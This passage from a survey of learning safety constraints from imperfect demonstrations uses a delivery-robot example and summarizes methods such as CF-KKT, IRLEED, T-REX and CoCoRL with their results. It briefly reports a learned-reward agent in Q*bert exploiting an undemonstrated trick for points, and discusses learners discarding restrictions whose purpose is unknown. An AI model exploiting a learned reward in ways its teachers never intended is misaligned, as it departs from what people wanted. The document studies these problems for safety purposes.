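| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 19 |
| Plain classifier | 47 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 84 | 33 | 33 |

No method was best in every task, and in the pendulum and swimmer tasks even the best method broke the limit in about 40 per cent of runs. A low violation rate can also mean that the learner did very little. In the walker task, the penalty method never broke the limit, but it earned less than a quarter of the reward that the maximum-likelihood method earned before any violation.

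For the benchmark, the researchers also made the experts act at random now and then, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the limit. The learners broke it more often as this share rose. The maximum-likelihood method performed best, but even its performance dropped sharply at 80 per cent. A network can therefore tolerate some violations, which the original rule cannot.

All the demonstrations in the benchmark came from programs trained with the true limit. The researchers could not use real drivers as the experts because nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers keep to. The results therefore provide little evidence about people, and none about people who are bad at the task.

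### Simulating the better route

In the alternating scheme, the learner finds the limit by going where the demonstrators did not. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous outside one. ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues, avoids new exploration by looking for higher-reward behaviour in existing records. But those records have to include runs that may have broken the limit, so somebody must have taken the risk earlier.

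Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October, remove this requirement. Glen Chou, who led the 2018 work, is one of the three. Their method, CF-KKT, returns to the idea of generating better trajectories and asking why nobody took them, but it no longer needs to be told how the robot moves. It works as follows:

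1. A neural network learns from the safe demonstrations to predict the result of each action.
2. The method takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered copies by adding random changes to the actions.
3. The network predicts where each copy would lead, and where the original actions would lead from the same starting point.
4. The method adds up the reward along each predicted stretch, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after it.
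5. It keeps the copies that score higher than the original, and treats them as examples of breaking the limit.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the last step is correct if the demonstration is the best permitted trajectory and the predictions of movement and future reward are perfect. If an altered stretch scored higher than the original without breaking a limit, the demonstrator could have followed it and continued in the best permitted way, earning a higher total reward. No permitted trajectory earns more than the demonstration, so the altered stretch must break a limit somewhere.

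The simulated violations do not show exactly where the limit lies, so CF-KKT also uses the demonstrations themselves. Let c(x) be the learned constraint, which is at most 0 where x is permitted. At the best permitted point, and leaving aside the terms for how the robot moves, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions (the KKT in the name) require that

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

Here ∇r and ∇c are the directions in which the reward and the constraint rise fastest, and λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the demonstrator. If someone could gain by moving further in some direction but doesn't, ∇r is not zero, so λ is not zero either. Then c must be zero, which means the person is exactly at the limit. For example, if someone walks right along the edge of a lawn when every step inwards would shorten the trip, we can infer from their path where the lawn begins.

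When the general form of the limit is known, these conditions can be enough to infer it from a single demonstration. A simulated running robot had to stay above a position of −3, and this simpler version of the method estimated the limit at −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, which is too strict. Zhang and colleagues link the error to that robot's demonstration, which fitted the conditions for an optimal trajectory less well.

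They tested the full method on four simulated mazes with obstacles of unknown shape. They measured the overlap between the true and the inferred forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43, even though ICSDICE was also given records of possibly unsafe runs. A planner that used the CF-KKT maps spent between 4 and 9 per cent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with the ICSDICE maps. Some of this time was due to the planner rather than the maps, since it clipped the corners of forbidden areas even with the true map.

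In five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which broke the limit in about 3 of every 1,000 time steps instead of 88. CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, but the robots' policies were still trained partly on the older records, after the learned constraint had filtered out the steps that looked unsafe.

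Zhang and colleagues also checked the simulated violations against the true limits. In every task, at least 92 per cent of the altered stretches that the method kept broke the limit at some point. Looking several steps ahead was sometimes essential. For the running robot, none of the kept stretches broke the limit at the first step, but 83 per cent were beyond it by the last.

Both sources of evidence were necessary. A learner that used only the simulated violations rejected every step in the older records, though between 26 and 77 per cent of them were permitted. A learner that used only the conditions on the demonstrations was too permissive in four of the five tasks. A learner that used both came much closer to the true share of permitted steps, though it was still somewhat too strict in all five tasks.

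The method still relies on a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations by the four-legged robot with joint limits rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations to 67 per 1,000 steps.

The demonstrators in these experiments were again computer programs that did the tasks well. The proof requires a demonstrator who could not have done better within the rules, but the volunteers could have. If a volunteer gets lost and drives around the same block twice, the simulation will show that skipping the second lap saves two minutes. CF-KKT will then wrongly count the shorter drive as evidence of a prohibition.

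## Forbidden, or merely too hard for the demonstrator

The volunteers' records never include the schoolyard or the canal path, although both are faster than the market street. Only the schoolyard is forbidden. The volunteers have overlooked the canal path, and some of them could not steer along anything so narrow. A learner that treats both routes as forbidden will never use the canal path, while one that treats both as too hard for the volunteers will eventually drive through the schoolyard.

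### What an avoided shortcut proves

Suppose that, before anyone drives, a shortcut has a 0.2 chance of being forbidden. If it is forbidden, nobody takes it. If it is allowed, each person still skips it with probability s, because they cannot manage it, do not know about it or do not care. By Bayes' rule, once n people have independently skipped the shortcut, the chance that it is forbidden is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × sⁿ).

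| Drivers | Chance of skipping an allowed shortcut (s) | After one skips it | After five skip it | Drivers needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.1 | 0.71 | over 0.99 | 2 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 20 |
| Unable | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no number is enough |

Two able drivers who stay off the shortcut are better evidence of a rule than twenty weak drivers who do the same. In the last row, sⁿ is always 1, so the estimate stays at 0.2 no matter how many deliveries the town records.

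The five weak drivers also have to be independent cases. Suppose 0.8 is an average over the 78% of people who can never manage the shortcut and the 22% who skip it one time in ten. If a single volunteer skips it on five mornings, the estimated probability that it is forbidden is only 0.24, because that volunteer's inability to steer there would explain all five skips.

A wrong estimate of s does more harm than a shortage of data. In the noisy-rationality model behind the previous section's likelihood rule, with β = 1, a volunteer skips an allowed canal path only 5 per cent of the time (s = 0.05). One delivery along the market street then raises the probability of a ban on the canal path from 0.2 to 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.99. The volunteers' real s is 1, meaning they always skip the canal path even when it is allowed, so neither delivery is evidence of a ban.

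### Why longer records do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the learner cannot, in general, work out s from the same records. A policy does not split uniquely into what a person wants and how well they plan, and observing the person in more environments does not change this. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because it fails to separate the true split from others that would badly mislead the learner. The missing information has to come from assumptions about people that the learner cannot get from observing them.

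In the robot's case, a skilled driver who believes the canal path is forbidden and a clumsy driver who knows it is allowed may make the same deliveries. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds that a person's behaviour reveals their preferences if one knows how their planning departs from rationality. An independent measurement of the driver's skill is therefore more useful than another year of delivery records.

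One way to estimate s is to test people where no rule is in question. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies the reverse of the volunteers' problem, in which a robot has to infer what its partner is physically able to do. It also needs an assumed model of how the partner chooses actions, and its demonstrations come from tasks without obstacles. The town could similarly mark out a lane as narrow as the canal path in an empty car park. If eight volunteers in ten go the long way round, s for the canal path is at least about 0.8.

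This measures steering but not ignorance. People seem to allow for ignorance unprompted when they explain one another's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained a character's choice of where to eat by preference or by a false belief, such as not knowing that a doughnut shop was open. Both kinds of explanation did better than explanations based on inconsistency over time. The formula above accounts for ignorance only through s, and the easiest way to estimate that part of s is probably to ask the volunteers whether they knew the path was there.

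### Options that people never had

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examine what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that people had certain options. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never saw the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy wrapping.

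They simulated people and robots on grid maps with patches of lava, and gave the robot various mistaken beliefs about the person's options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so many such errors are harmless. The worst losses came when the robot imagined a best option the person did not have and also overlooked options she did have. These losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses from the two most similar kinds of mistake.

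The reason is that she chooses the best option open to her, which can then be the worst of those the robot considers. The robot therefore infers roughly the opposite of what she wants. If it had also known which worse options she turned down, its inference could not have gone so far wrong. A record of the routes the volunteers considered and rejected would therefore be useful alongside the record of the routes they drove.

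Some constraint-inference methods already exclude some of what people could not do. Chou and colleagues count a route that scores better than the demonstrated one as avoided only if the known limits on movement and steering would have let the demonstrator follow it. This excludes physically impossible routes, but not routes that the robot can drive and the volunteers cannot.

Even when the inference succeeds, the learned constraint depends on what the demonstrators' machine could do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraints learned from safe demonstrations mark the states from which failure is inevitable, not the states in which it has already happened. These are the lost states described earlier. If the volunteers' cart needs two metres to stop from full speed, the learned limit for a cart heading for the canal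 at that speed lies two metres from the edge, even though the actual prohibition is on falling in. That margin would be larger than necessary for a robot with better brakes and too small for one with worse brakes.

### Estimating each person's skill

Since so much depends on s, a learner could try to estimate skill person by person while it infers the reward. Beliaev and colleagues' 2022 method, which gives more weight to demonstrators who seem expert, treats everyone as a noisy version of an expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add a second kind of weakness. When actions have predictable results, their model gives person i a probability of producing trajectory τ proportional to

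exp(βᵢ [R(τ) + εᵢ(τ)]).

R is the reward that everyone ought to pursue, εᵢ is person i's mistake about it, and βᵢ is how consistently that person acts on what they believe. The method, IRLEED, adjusts all three until the model's behaviour matches the demonstrations. People with a high βᵢ count for more in the estimate of R.

In grid tests with five simulated demonstrators at a time, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3 per cent more reward than those from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The gain was especially clear when the demonstrators acted consistently on mistaken beliefs. In a simulated moon landing with demonstrators who were both mistaken and inconsistent, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.81 times for the same underlying method without the expertise estimates. But when Beliaev and Pedarsani added runs from two weaker programs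 to an expert's run on a hopping robot, IRLEED did worse than it did with the expert's run alone.

The model has trouble distinguishing mistakes that everybody makes from the true reward. It uses only the sum R + εᵢ, so adding something to R and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves its predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution and that they cannot guarantee finding it. In practice, they discourage large values of εᵢ, which moves any shared mistake into R.

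Suppose the canal path is worth three minutes more than the market street, but all ten volunteers drive as if it were worth three minutes less. Their driving is equally consistent with a correct R and ten personal mistakes of −6, or with an R that is wrong by 6 and no personal mistakes. IRLEED selects the second explanation. The volunteers' avoidance of the schoolyard ends up in R in the same way, so IRLEED does not separate the prohibition from the blind spot.

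### Ranking poor demonstrations

Rankings supply information that the driving lacks, because someone who drives badly may still know which of two deliveries went better. T-REX, a 2019 ranking method by Brown and colleagues, trains a neural network on pairs of short clips to give the clip from the better run a higher total reward. OSIL later used the same comparison formula for costs.

For each of eight Atari games, the demonstrations were twelve runs by a program at different stages of its training. T-REX beat the best of them in seven games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. When paid crowd workers ranked the runs, they put only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked recordings of human novices, it beat the best person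 in three of five games.

The most striking score was in Q*bert, where the best demonstration earned 800 points and T-REX earned 32,346. The learner had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board for points, which no demonstrator had done.

The game allows the Q*bert trick, but the trick shows that a learned reward can lead an agent far from the demonstrations. If the volunteers rank their deliveries by time, the network will assign higher reward to whatever goes with a quick delivery. None of the ranked runs enters the schoolyard, so nothing in the ranking lowers the schoolyard's value. A ranking can teach a prohibition only if at least one of the ranked runs breaks it. The staged Sunday drive through the school gate would work, provided that somebody ranks it last even though its eight-minute time would put it first.

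### Stating how far short each person falls

Instead of estimating skill from the driving, one can ask somebody to declare it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attach to each demonstrator k a number εₖ, the most by which that person's policy could fall short of the best. They then keep every reward function R for which

max R(π) − R(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

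R(π) is the total reward of policy π, πₖ is the demonstrator's policy, and the maximum is over all policies. The remaining reward functions form a *feasible reward set*, which does not depend on any assumption about how people make mistakes.

The volunteers' case illustrates the effect of the declared number. Here, reward is measured in minutes, and a prohibition is a penalty so large that incurring it is never worthwhile. The volunteers take 15 minutes.

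| What is forbidden | Best remaining route | Volunteers' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Schoolyard | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Schoolyard and canal path | 15 minutes | none |

With a declared bound of three minutes, the first row is ruled out and the other two remain. The robot concludes that it must not cross the schoolyard but leaves open whether the canal path is forbidden, as it should given the evidence. A bound of zero would rule out the true row, and a bound of seven would leave open the possibility that the schoolyard is allowed. As with Chou and colleagues' δ, whoever sets the bound has to know roughly how much better the volunteers could have done.

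Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It always shrinks if the new person's bound is below α/m, where α is the share of time they spend on acts nobody had shown before, and m is the number of different acts already shown. For a newcomer who spends 30 per cent of the time on new acts when the others have shown 60, the bound has to be below 0.005. The bounds are small because the paper scales rewards to add up to 1 over all possible acts. In the volunteers' case, one cyclist who takes the canal path, and whose driving nobody thinks is disastrous, removes the last row of the table.

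Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that either of two conditions makes the best policy optimal, or nearly so, under every reward that survives. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and has low bounds. The second is that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to their declared bound and the reward would push them over it. The second condition doesn't require any demonstrator to be good, but in practice it calls for many people with different strengths and accurate bounds. Both results fail if a declared bound is too low.

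Their main experiment is close to the canal-path problem. They hid 20 shortcut portals on a 20-by-20 grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one. They then measured, under the learned reward, how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A method based on the noisy-rationality model barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the reward to what most people did most of the time. All the demonstrators had the same rough bound of 0.1, so the declared bounds did not have to be very exact.

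A smaller test used a language model. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made mistakes with the other four. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The comparison method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

By the end of both tests, however, somebody knew each portal and each tool, and neither test included anything forbidden. To choose among the surviving rewards, the paper also suggests an optional penalty on those that make undemonstrated acts look optimal. For the robot, that penalty would count against rewards that favor either the canal path or the schoolyard.

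### Robots that can do more than their teachers

Sometimes a person knows exactly what to do, but the equipment limits what they can demonstrate. A robot arm can move in several directions at once, but a common kind of joystick lets a person control only one axis at a time. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents LfCD-GRIP, a method for learning from people under such restrictions.

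The method learns only how close each state is to the goal and does not use the teachers' actions. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, with δ slightly below 1, and the learner's reward for each move is the rise in this value. To handle states that no teacher visited, the method predicts each state's value several times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats the value as reliable if the predictions agree. When the learner's own run passes through two reliable states, the states in between get values that rise smoothly from one to the other. The learner is therefore rewarded for progress throughout a shortcut between familiar states.

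On a real robot arm, the resulting policy picked up an object in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds. In a simulated maze, where the teachers could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, LfCD-GRIP reached the goal every time, and all of its actions were outside the teachers' limits.

This is a good result if the limits came only from the joystick, but the same procedure would also discard a norm. Suppose each step takes one minute and δ = 0.9. The library has a value of 1, and the depot, 15 steps away by the market street, has a value of 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. Suppose also that during training the robot crosses the schoolyard and gets from the depot to the library, both trusted states, in eight minutes. The middle of the schoolyard then gets a value of 0.45. Four minutes along the market street, the value is only 0.31, so the method would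 reward the robot for crossing the schoolyard.

Li and colleagues assume that their teachers reach the right goal and act as well as their restrictions allow, but do not ask why a restriction exists. Their simulated teachers were restricted to small movements, which the paper describes as imitating control that people limit "for safety and reliability". An arm produces the same demonstrations whether it moves slowly because of its joystick or because someone is standing beside it. The experiments measured success and the time taken, so they would not have shown the difference.

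Restrictions that come from equipment are usually documented, so the learner can check the documentation before dropping one. The joystick moves one axis at a time, according to its manual, so the learner may drop that restriction. The volunteers slow to walking pace outside the school for no documented reason. The learner should keep a restriction like this until someone confirms that it is only a habit.

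### The same rule on different errands

The methods so far try to correct for what a fixed group of people could not do. The other approach is to change the evidence so that what demonstrators cannot do no longer coincides with what is forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) does this by varying the task and looking for a single constraint that holds across tasks with different, known rewards. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

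Their method alternates between two steps, much as Anwar and colleagues' does, but with a separate learner for each task. Once the learners have found their best policies under the current constraint, the method chooses the cost function C that makes the following sum as large as possible, apart from a term that keeps C simple:

Σ [C(learner on task k) − C(expert on task k)].

When the expert demonstrates only one task, this approach tends to penalize everything the expert did not visit. Demonstrations of other tasks correct that error, as the errand to the boathouse did for the detour round the pond.

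The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so incurred a penalty that was not given to the method. A network trained on one task inferred extra walls, which would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

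To determine the constraint exactly, the method needs as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must keep each expert from earning a better reward. Even a 5-by-5 grid with four moves would require 100 policies. Kim, Swamy and colleagues consider exact recovery unnecessary. They prove that, given enough tasks drawn at random from a pool, the learner will be about as safe as the experts and perform about as well, on average, over new tasks from the same pool.

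The method can be useful even when the experts are imperfect. In two single-task tests, random noise in the experts' actions kept the method from recovering the exact constraint, but the learner still outperformed the experts and was just as safe. Random noise is a mild form of weakness, though, because it sends people to slightly wrong places rather than keeping them away from the same place every time.

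Asking the volunteers to deliver a parcel to a houseboat would give them a reason to use the canal path. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice of errand by picking the start and end points that should most reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The method worked on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, but it assumed that the demonstrations were optimal. With weak demonstrators, the choice should also depend on difficulty, because an errand that nobody can manage leaves s at 1. If the volunteers cannot steer along the canal at all, they will avoid it on every errand, just as they avoid the schoolyard.

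### The same rule for different people

Skill varies between people, but a prohibition usually applies to everyone. If beginners always avoid a shortcut that good drivers often take, it is probably just too hard for the beginners. If both groups avoid it equally, it is more likely to be forbidden. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a ban is 0.43 after five weak drivers skip the shortcut. It rises to 0.88 if one able driver also skips it, and falls to zero if one law-abiding driver takes it. So the town would do better to recruit one good driver for a morning than several more poor ones for a month.

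Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use variety in what people want. Their data consist of pairs of trajectories with a label for the one that a user prefers. Daniel Brown, who also led the T-REX work, and Qian Lin split the reward behind these labels into two parts:

reward for user z = personal part for z + shared part.

The personal part might favour high speed for one user and low speed for another. The shared part is −K for an unsafe act and 0 for anything else.

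Everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one if K exceeds 2LM, where L is the number of steps in a trajectory and M is the largest personal reward or penalty for a single step. With ten steps and personal rewards of at most 1, K has to be above 20. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data from such a crowd also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

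The same model picks up personal tastes too, and one group can take it over. With unlimited data, it ranks each trajectory by how often it would win against the others, averaged over all users. Suppose there are T trajectories in total, and that for any two on which users disagree, a certain group places at least N others between them. If the group supplies more than

(T − 1) / (N + T)

of the data, the model's ranking becomes identical to that group's ranking. With ten trajectories and N = 2, the threshold is 75 per cent. It is never below half. If most of the raters in town like to see the robot pass the shops, a robot trained on the combined ratings will learn to keep out of the schoolyard, but it will also learn to favour the market street.

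Their remedy is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. A network infers each user's type from their labels, and the method learns a separate low-level policy, or *skill*, for each type. For a new task, another policy, trained only on that task's reward, chooses which skill to use at each step. If the labels were right and the skills are well trained, every skill respects the shared limits, so a combination of them should too.

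In six simulated environments, Lin and Brown compared two versions of this method with a program that had access to the true safety signal. The two versions earned 93 and 92 per cent of that program's reward on average. Their safety violations were 3 and 2 per cent of those of a learner trained on the task reward alone. An equal-weight sum of the task reward and the crowd's reward model gave 82 per cent of the reward and 5 per cent of the violations. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, this method's average scores fell by less than 0.02, while those of the equal-weight sum fell by at least 0.1.

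They also ran a small test with text, in which a program chose between pairs of candidate responses, some of them harmful. Eighty per cent of the labels came from one user. A learner that ignored safety scored 0.95 on the task, with a harm cost of 0.24. The new method reduced the harm cost to zero but scored only 0.75 on the task.

Formulas generated all the labels in these experiments, and every simulated user agreed about what was unsafe. When the researchers flipped labels at random, safety got worse but the task reward hardly changed, so the task score alone would not have revealed the problem. Real raters also agree on things other than prohibitions. If they all distrust the canal path because nobody drives there, their distrust enters the shared part along with the rule about the schoolyard. The skills will then leave the path out, and no combination of them will restore it. The convex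 safe sets discussed next have the same weakness.

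## Whether what nobody showed is allowed

No volunteer has driven along the canal path or objected to it, but the robot must still either use it or avoid it. A learner therefore needs a *default*, a rule for acts that no demonstrator took. A *strict default* forbids all such acts, and a *permissive default* allows any that nobody has ruled out.

Under a strict default, the robot can do only what its teachers did, so its deliveries to the library will always take fifteen minutes. Under a permissive default, it will find the canal path and save three minutes, but it may also find a shortcut through the hospital's ambulance bay. No volunteer has mentioned the bay, because it never occurred to them that a parcel robot might go there.

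Most of the methods described so far have a built-in default for acts nobody showed. A blocker trained on vetoes is permissive, since it lets through anything that doesn't look like an act people blocked. Scobee and Sastry's search is also permissive, because it starts with nothing forbidden. Plain copying is strict in practice, because the learned policy gives almost no probability to acts outside the records.

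### Forbidding whatever nobody did

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, take the strict default about as far as it will go. Their learner watches others perform a task and then classifies the actions in each state:

1. If everyone took the same action there, the learner treats that action as obligatory.
2. If people took different actions, it treats each of those actions as permitted.
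3. It treats every other action as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

The learner then practises the task by reinforcement learning, but it has a choice only where the demonstrators differed. Since every volunteer goes straight on at the corner by the canal, the robot must too. The strict default has turned the prohibition "keep out of the schoolyard" into a poor prescription, "take the market street". If even one volunteer turned off there, both actions would be permitted, and the robot could try each and keep the faster one.

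Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where the learner had to reach the shopping baskets from any point in the store. Of the floor's 437 squares, 349 were accessible and not already next to the baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had an obligatory action for 278 of these, or 80 per cent. Because it had few choices left to make, it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training. An ordinary learner, free to try anything, needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to do well. The restricted learner also broke none of the store's rules, whereas an ordinary learner practising the full shopping task could break them more than 50 times in one early round.

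The demonstrator was a program that had learned the task by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each broken rule. This one program produced all 1,000 runs, so the 278 obligations probably reflect its habits more than they reflect the store. The simulation checks for twelve norms, such as not bumping into other shoppers, and none of them prescribes a route to the baskets.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner considers obligatory may only be the best one, and that an action it never saw may only be suboptimal rather than forbidden. This confusion does little harm when the demonstrator is skilled, because the learner mostly loses bad options, but it does more harm with the volunteers.

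The learner can still outperform its teachers by combining parts of their trips. Suppose one volunteer reaches the fountain in four minutes and the station nine minutes later, while another takes seven minutes and then five. Their trips take 13 and 12 minutes, but because both pass the fountain, the robot can learn to combine the faster half of each and arrive in nine. More volunteers would give the robot more to combine, but it would still treat the canal path as prohibited until one of them drives along it.

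The method can also infer broader obligations. It compared two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists to find places that both shoppers visited and facts that changed from one such place to the next. From these, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave. Paying is a real norm, since the simulation counts leaving without paying as shoplifting, but a basket is optional because the store also has carts. Both shoppers got a basket and paid, so the method could not tell which was required.

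A strict default also leaves the learner with no permitted way to recover when something pushes it off course. If a delivery van forces the robot onto the canal path, where nobody has shown any action, the robot isn't allowed even to drive back. Scheutz and Little avoided this problem in their tests by assuming that every action succeeds. For less predictable settings, they suggest trying actions until the learner is back in a familiar state, or consulting an AI model with general knowledge of such places.

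### Allowing mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, allow some, but not all, behavior that nobody demonstrated. Their method, CoCoRL, lets the learner do anything equivalent to a mixture of safe policies that people have demonstrated. The demonstrators must share the same limits, but they can have different aims, which the learner doesn't need to know.

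CoCoRL describes each policy by its average features, such as how long it spends close to other vehicles. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these features, with weights and a ceiling d that the learner doesn't know. Suppose Ann's policy and Ben's policy both keep an expected cost C at or below d. Before each trip, the robot tosses a weighted coin and drives like Ann with probability λ and like Ben otherwise. Its expected cost is then

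λ C(Ann) + (1 − λ) C(Ben) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d.

So the mixture also stays within the limit, even though nobody has told the robot what the limit is. The same argument works for any number of people and limits. In mathematical terms, the set of permitted policies is *convex*, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

CoCoRL's *safe set* consists of all policies whose average features equal those of some mixture of the demonstrators' policies. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in it obeys all the limits. The proof assumes that the demonstrators are safe, but they can be bad at the task. A policy in the set can follow a route that nobody has driven, instead of choosing among the demonstrators' policies at random, as long as its average features match those of a mixture.

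### Three drivers and two limits

Suppose the town lets the robot average at most 0.7 minutes per delivery blocking the pavement and at most 0.7 minutes in the cycle lane. The robot doesn't have these limits. It has records from three drivers, A, B and C, and has four other policies to evaluate.

| Policy | Pavement | Cycle lane | Within the real limits? | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
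| Driver A | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Driver B | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Driver C | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Half A, half B | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| Hurried | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Pavement-hogging | 0.8 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Extra careful | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes | no |

The hurried policy spends 1.2 minutes on the two nuisances combined. No driver spends more than 0.8, so no mixture of drivers can either, and CoCoRL rejects the policy although it is safe. The rejection is sensible given only these records, because the town's rule could have been a single limit of 0.8 minutes on the two combined, which all three drivers would have obeyed and the hurried policy would break.

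Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the safe set, there are possible limits that every demonstrator obeys but the policy breaks. The boundaries of the safe set are one example of such limits. A learner that allows a policy outside the safe set is therefore relying on information that the demonstrations do not contain.

The town may have such information. CoCoRL rejects the extra-careful policy because it treats the features as plain numbers and doesn't assume that less blocking is better. If the town knows that both nuisances can only do harm, the robot may also use any policy that causes no more of either than some mixture does. In this example, that would expand the safe set from about a quarter of the combinations that the real limits allow to 57 per cent, though the hurried policy would still be outside it.

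We can replace the three drivers with timid novices who stay away from pavements and cycle lanes as much as they can. Their figures are (0.05, 0.10), (0.10, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.15). The mixtures of these three cover less than one per cent of what the limits allow. This kind of low skill leaves the robot just as safe as before, but forces it to refuse almost every new policy, however harmless.

If a fourth driver, a reckless novice, spends 0.9 minutes on the pavement and the town leaves that driver in the records, CoCoRL will accept the same behaviour from the robot. Lindner and colleagues name the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation, along with the need for someone to supply the features.

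### The features decide what counts as new

If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, a mixture's reward is an average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it can't exceed the best of them. In that case, as Lindner and colleagues point out, CoCoRL returns the same policies as a simple program that stores every demonstrator's policy and picks whichever suits the new task best.

The robot can do better than the volunteers only if its reward depends on something the features leave out. In the example with three drivers, the features are minutes on the pavement and minutes in the cycle lane, and neither determines travel time. A trip along the canal path could have the same two values as an even mix of A and B, so CoCoRL would allow it. But if someone adds "minutes on the canal path" as a feature, the robot can no longer take that path, because every volunteer spent zero minutes on it.

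Leaving a feature out has the opposite effect. If nobody lists "minutes in the schoolyard", the robot may cross the schoolyard any number of times, because CoCoRL restricts only what the features measure. Lindner and colleagues note that in a small world, using every pair of state and action as a feature makes the guarantee hold without any further assumption about the costs. But then the robot can take only actions that somebody has already shown, as under the strict default.

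### When more demonstrators help

Adding a safe demonstrator can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. Lindner and colleagues prove that the learner's expected loss from staying inside this set approaches zero as demonstrators are added, under three conditions. Rewards must be weighted sums of the features, the learner's tasks must come from the same distribution as the demonstrators', and each demonstrator must do their own task as well as the limits allow.

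The reason is geometric. The permitted combinations form a shape with a limited number of corners, and for any reward of this kind some corner is the best permitted policy. Demonstrators who do their own tasks perfectly will show the corners one after another. If the shape has N corners, the chance of any loss on a new task is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrators. In the example above, the permitted combinations form a square with four corners, assuming the robot can achieve them all. Getting the chance down to 10 per cent takes 146 drivers.

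Another version of the theorem assumes the noisy-rationality model instead of perfect performance. Under that model every permitted policy has some chance of appearing, so the demonstrations will eventually include the corners. But the guarantee is very weak. With two features, β = 1 and a typical discount on later rewards (γ = 0.9), it requires about 1.8 billion demonstrators. That is the worst case, and far fewer were enough in the experiments.

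Neither version applies to the timid novices, because they stay near (0.1, 0.1) on every errand instead of spreading over everything the limits allow. Recording another thousand of these novices would hardly enlarge the safe set.

### CoCoRL at the crossroads

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids, where a program had to reach goals without visiting certain cells too often. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all failed to learn safe policies, even when they were given the demonstrators' rewards.

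A reward can't express some limits. Suppose the town lets the robot use each of two streets for at most half of its trips. The only permitted policy is to split the trips evenly. But whatever the rewards for the two streets, always using one of them will be among the best policies, even though it breaks the rule.

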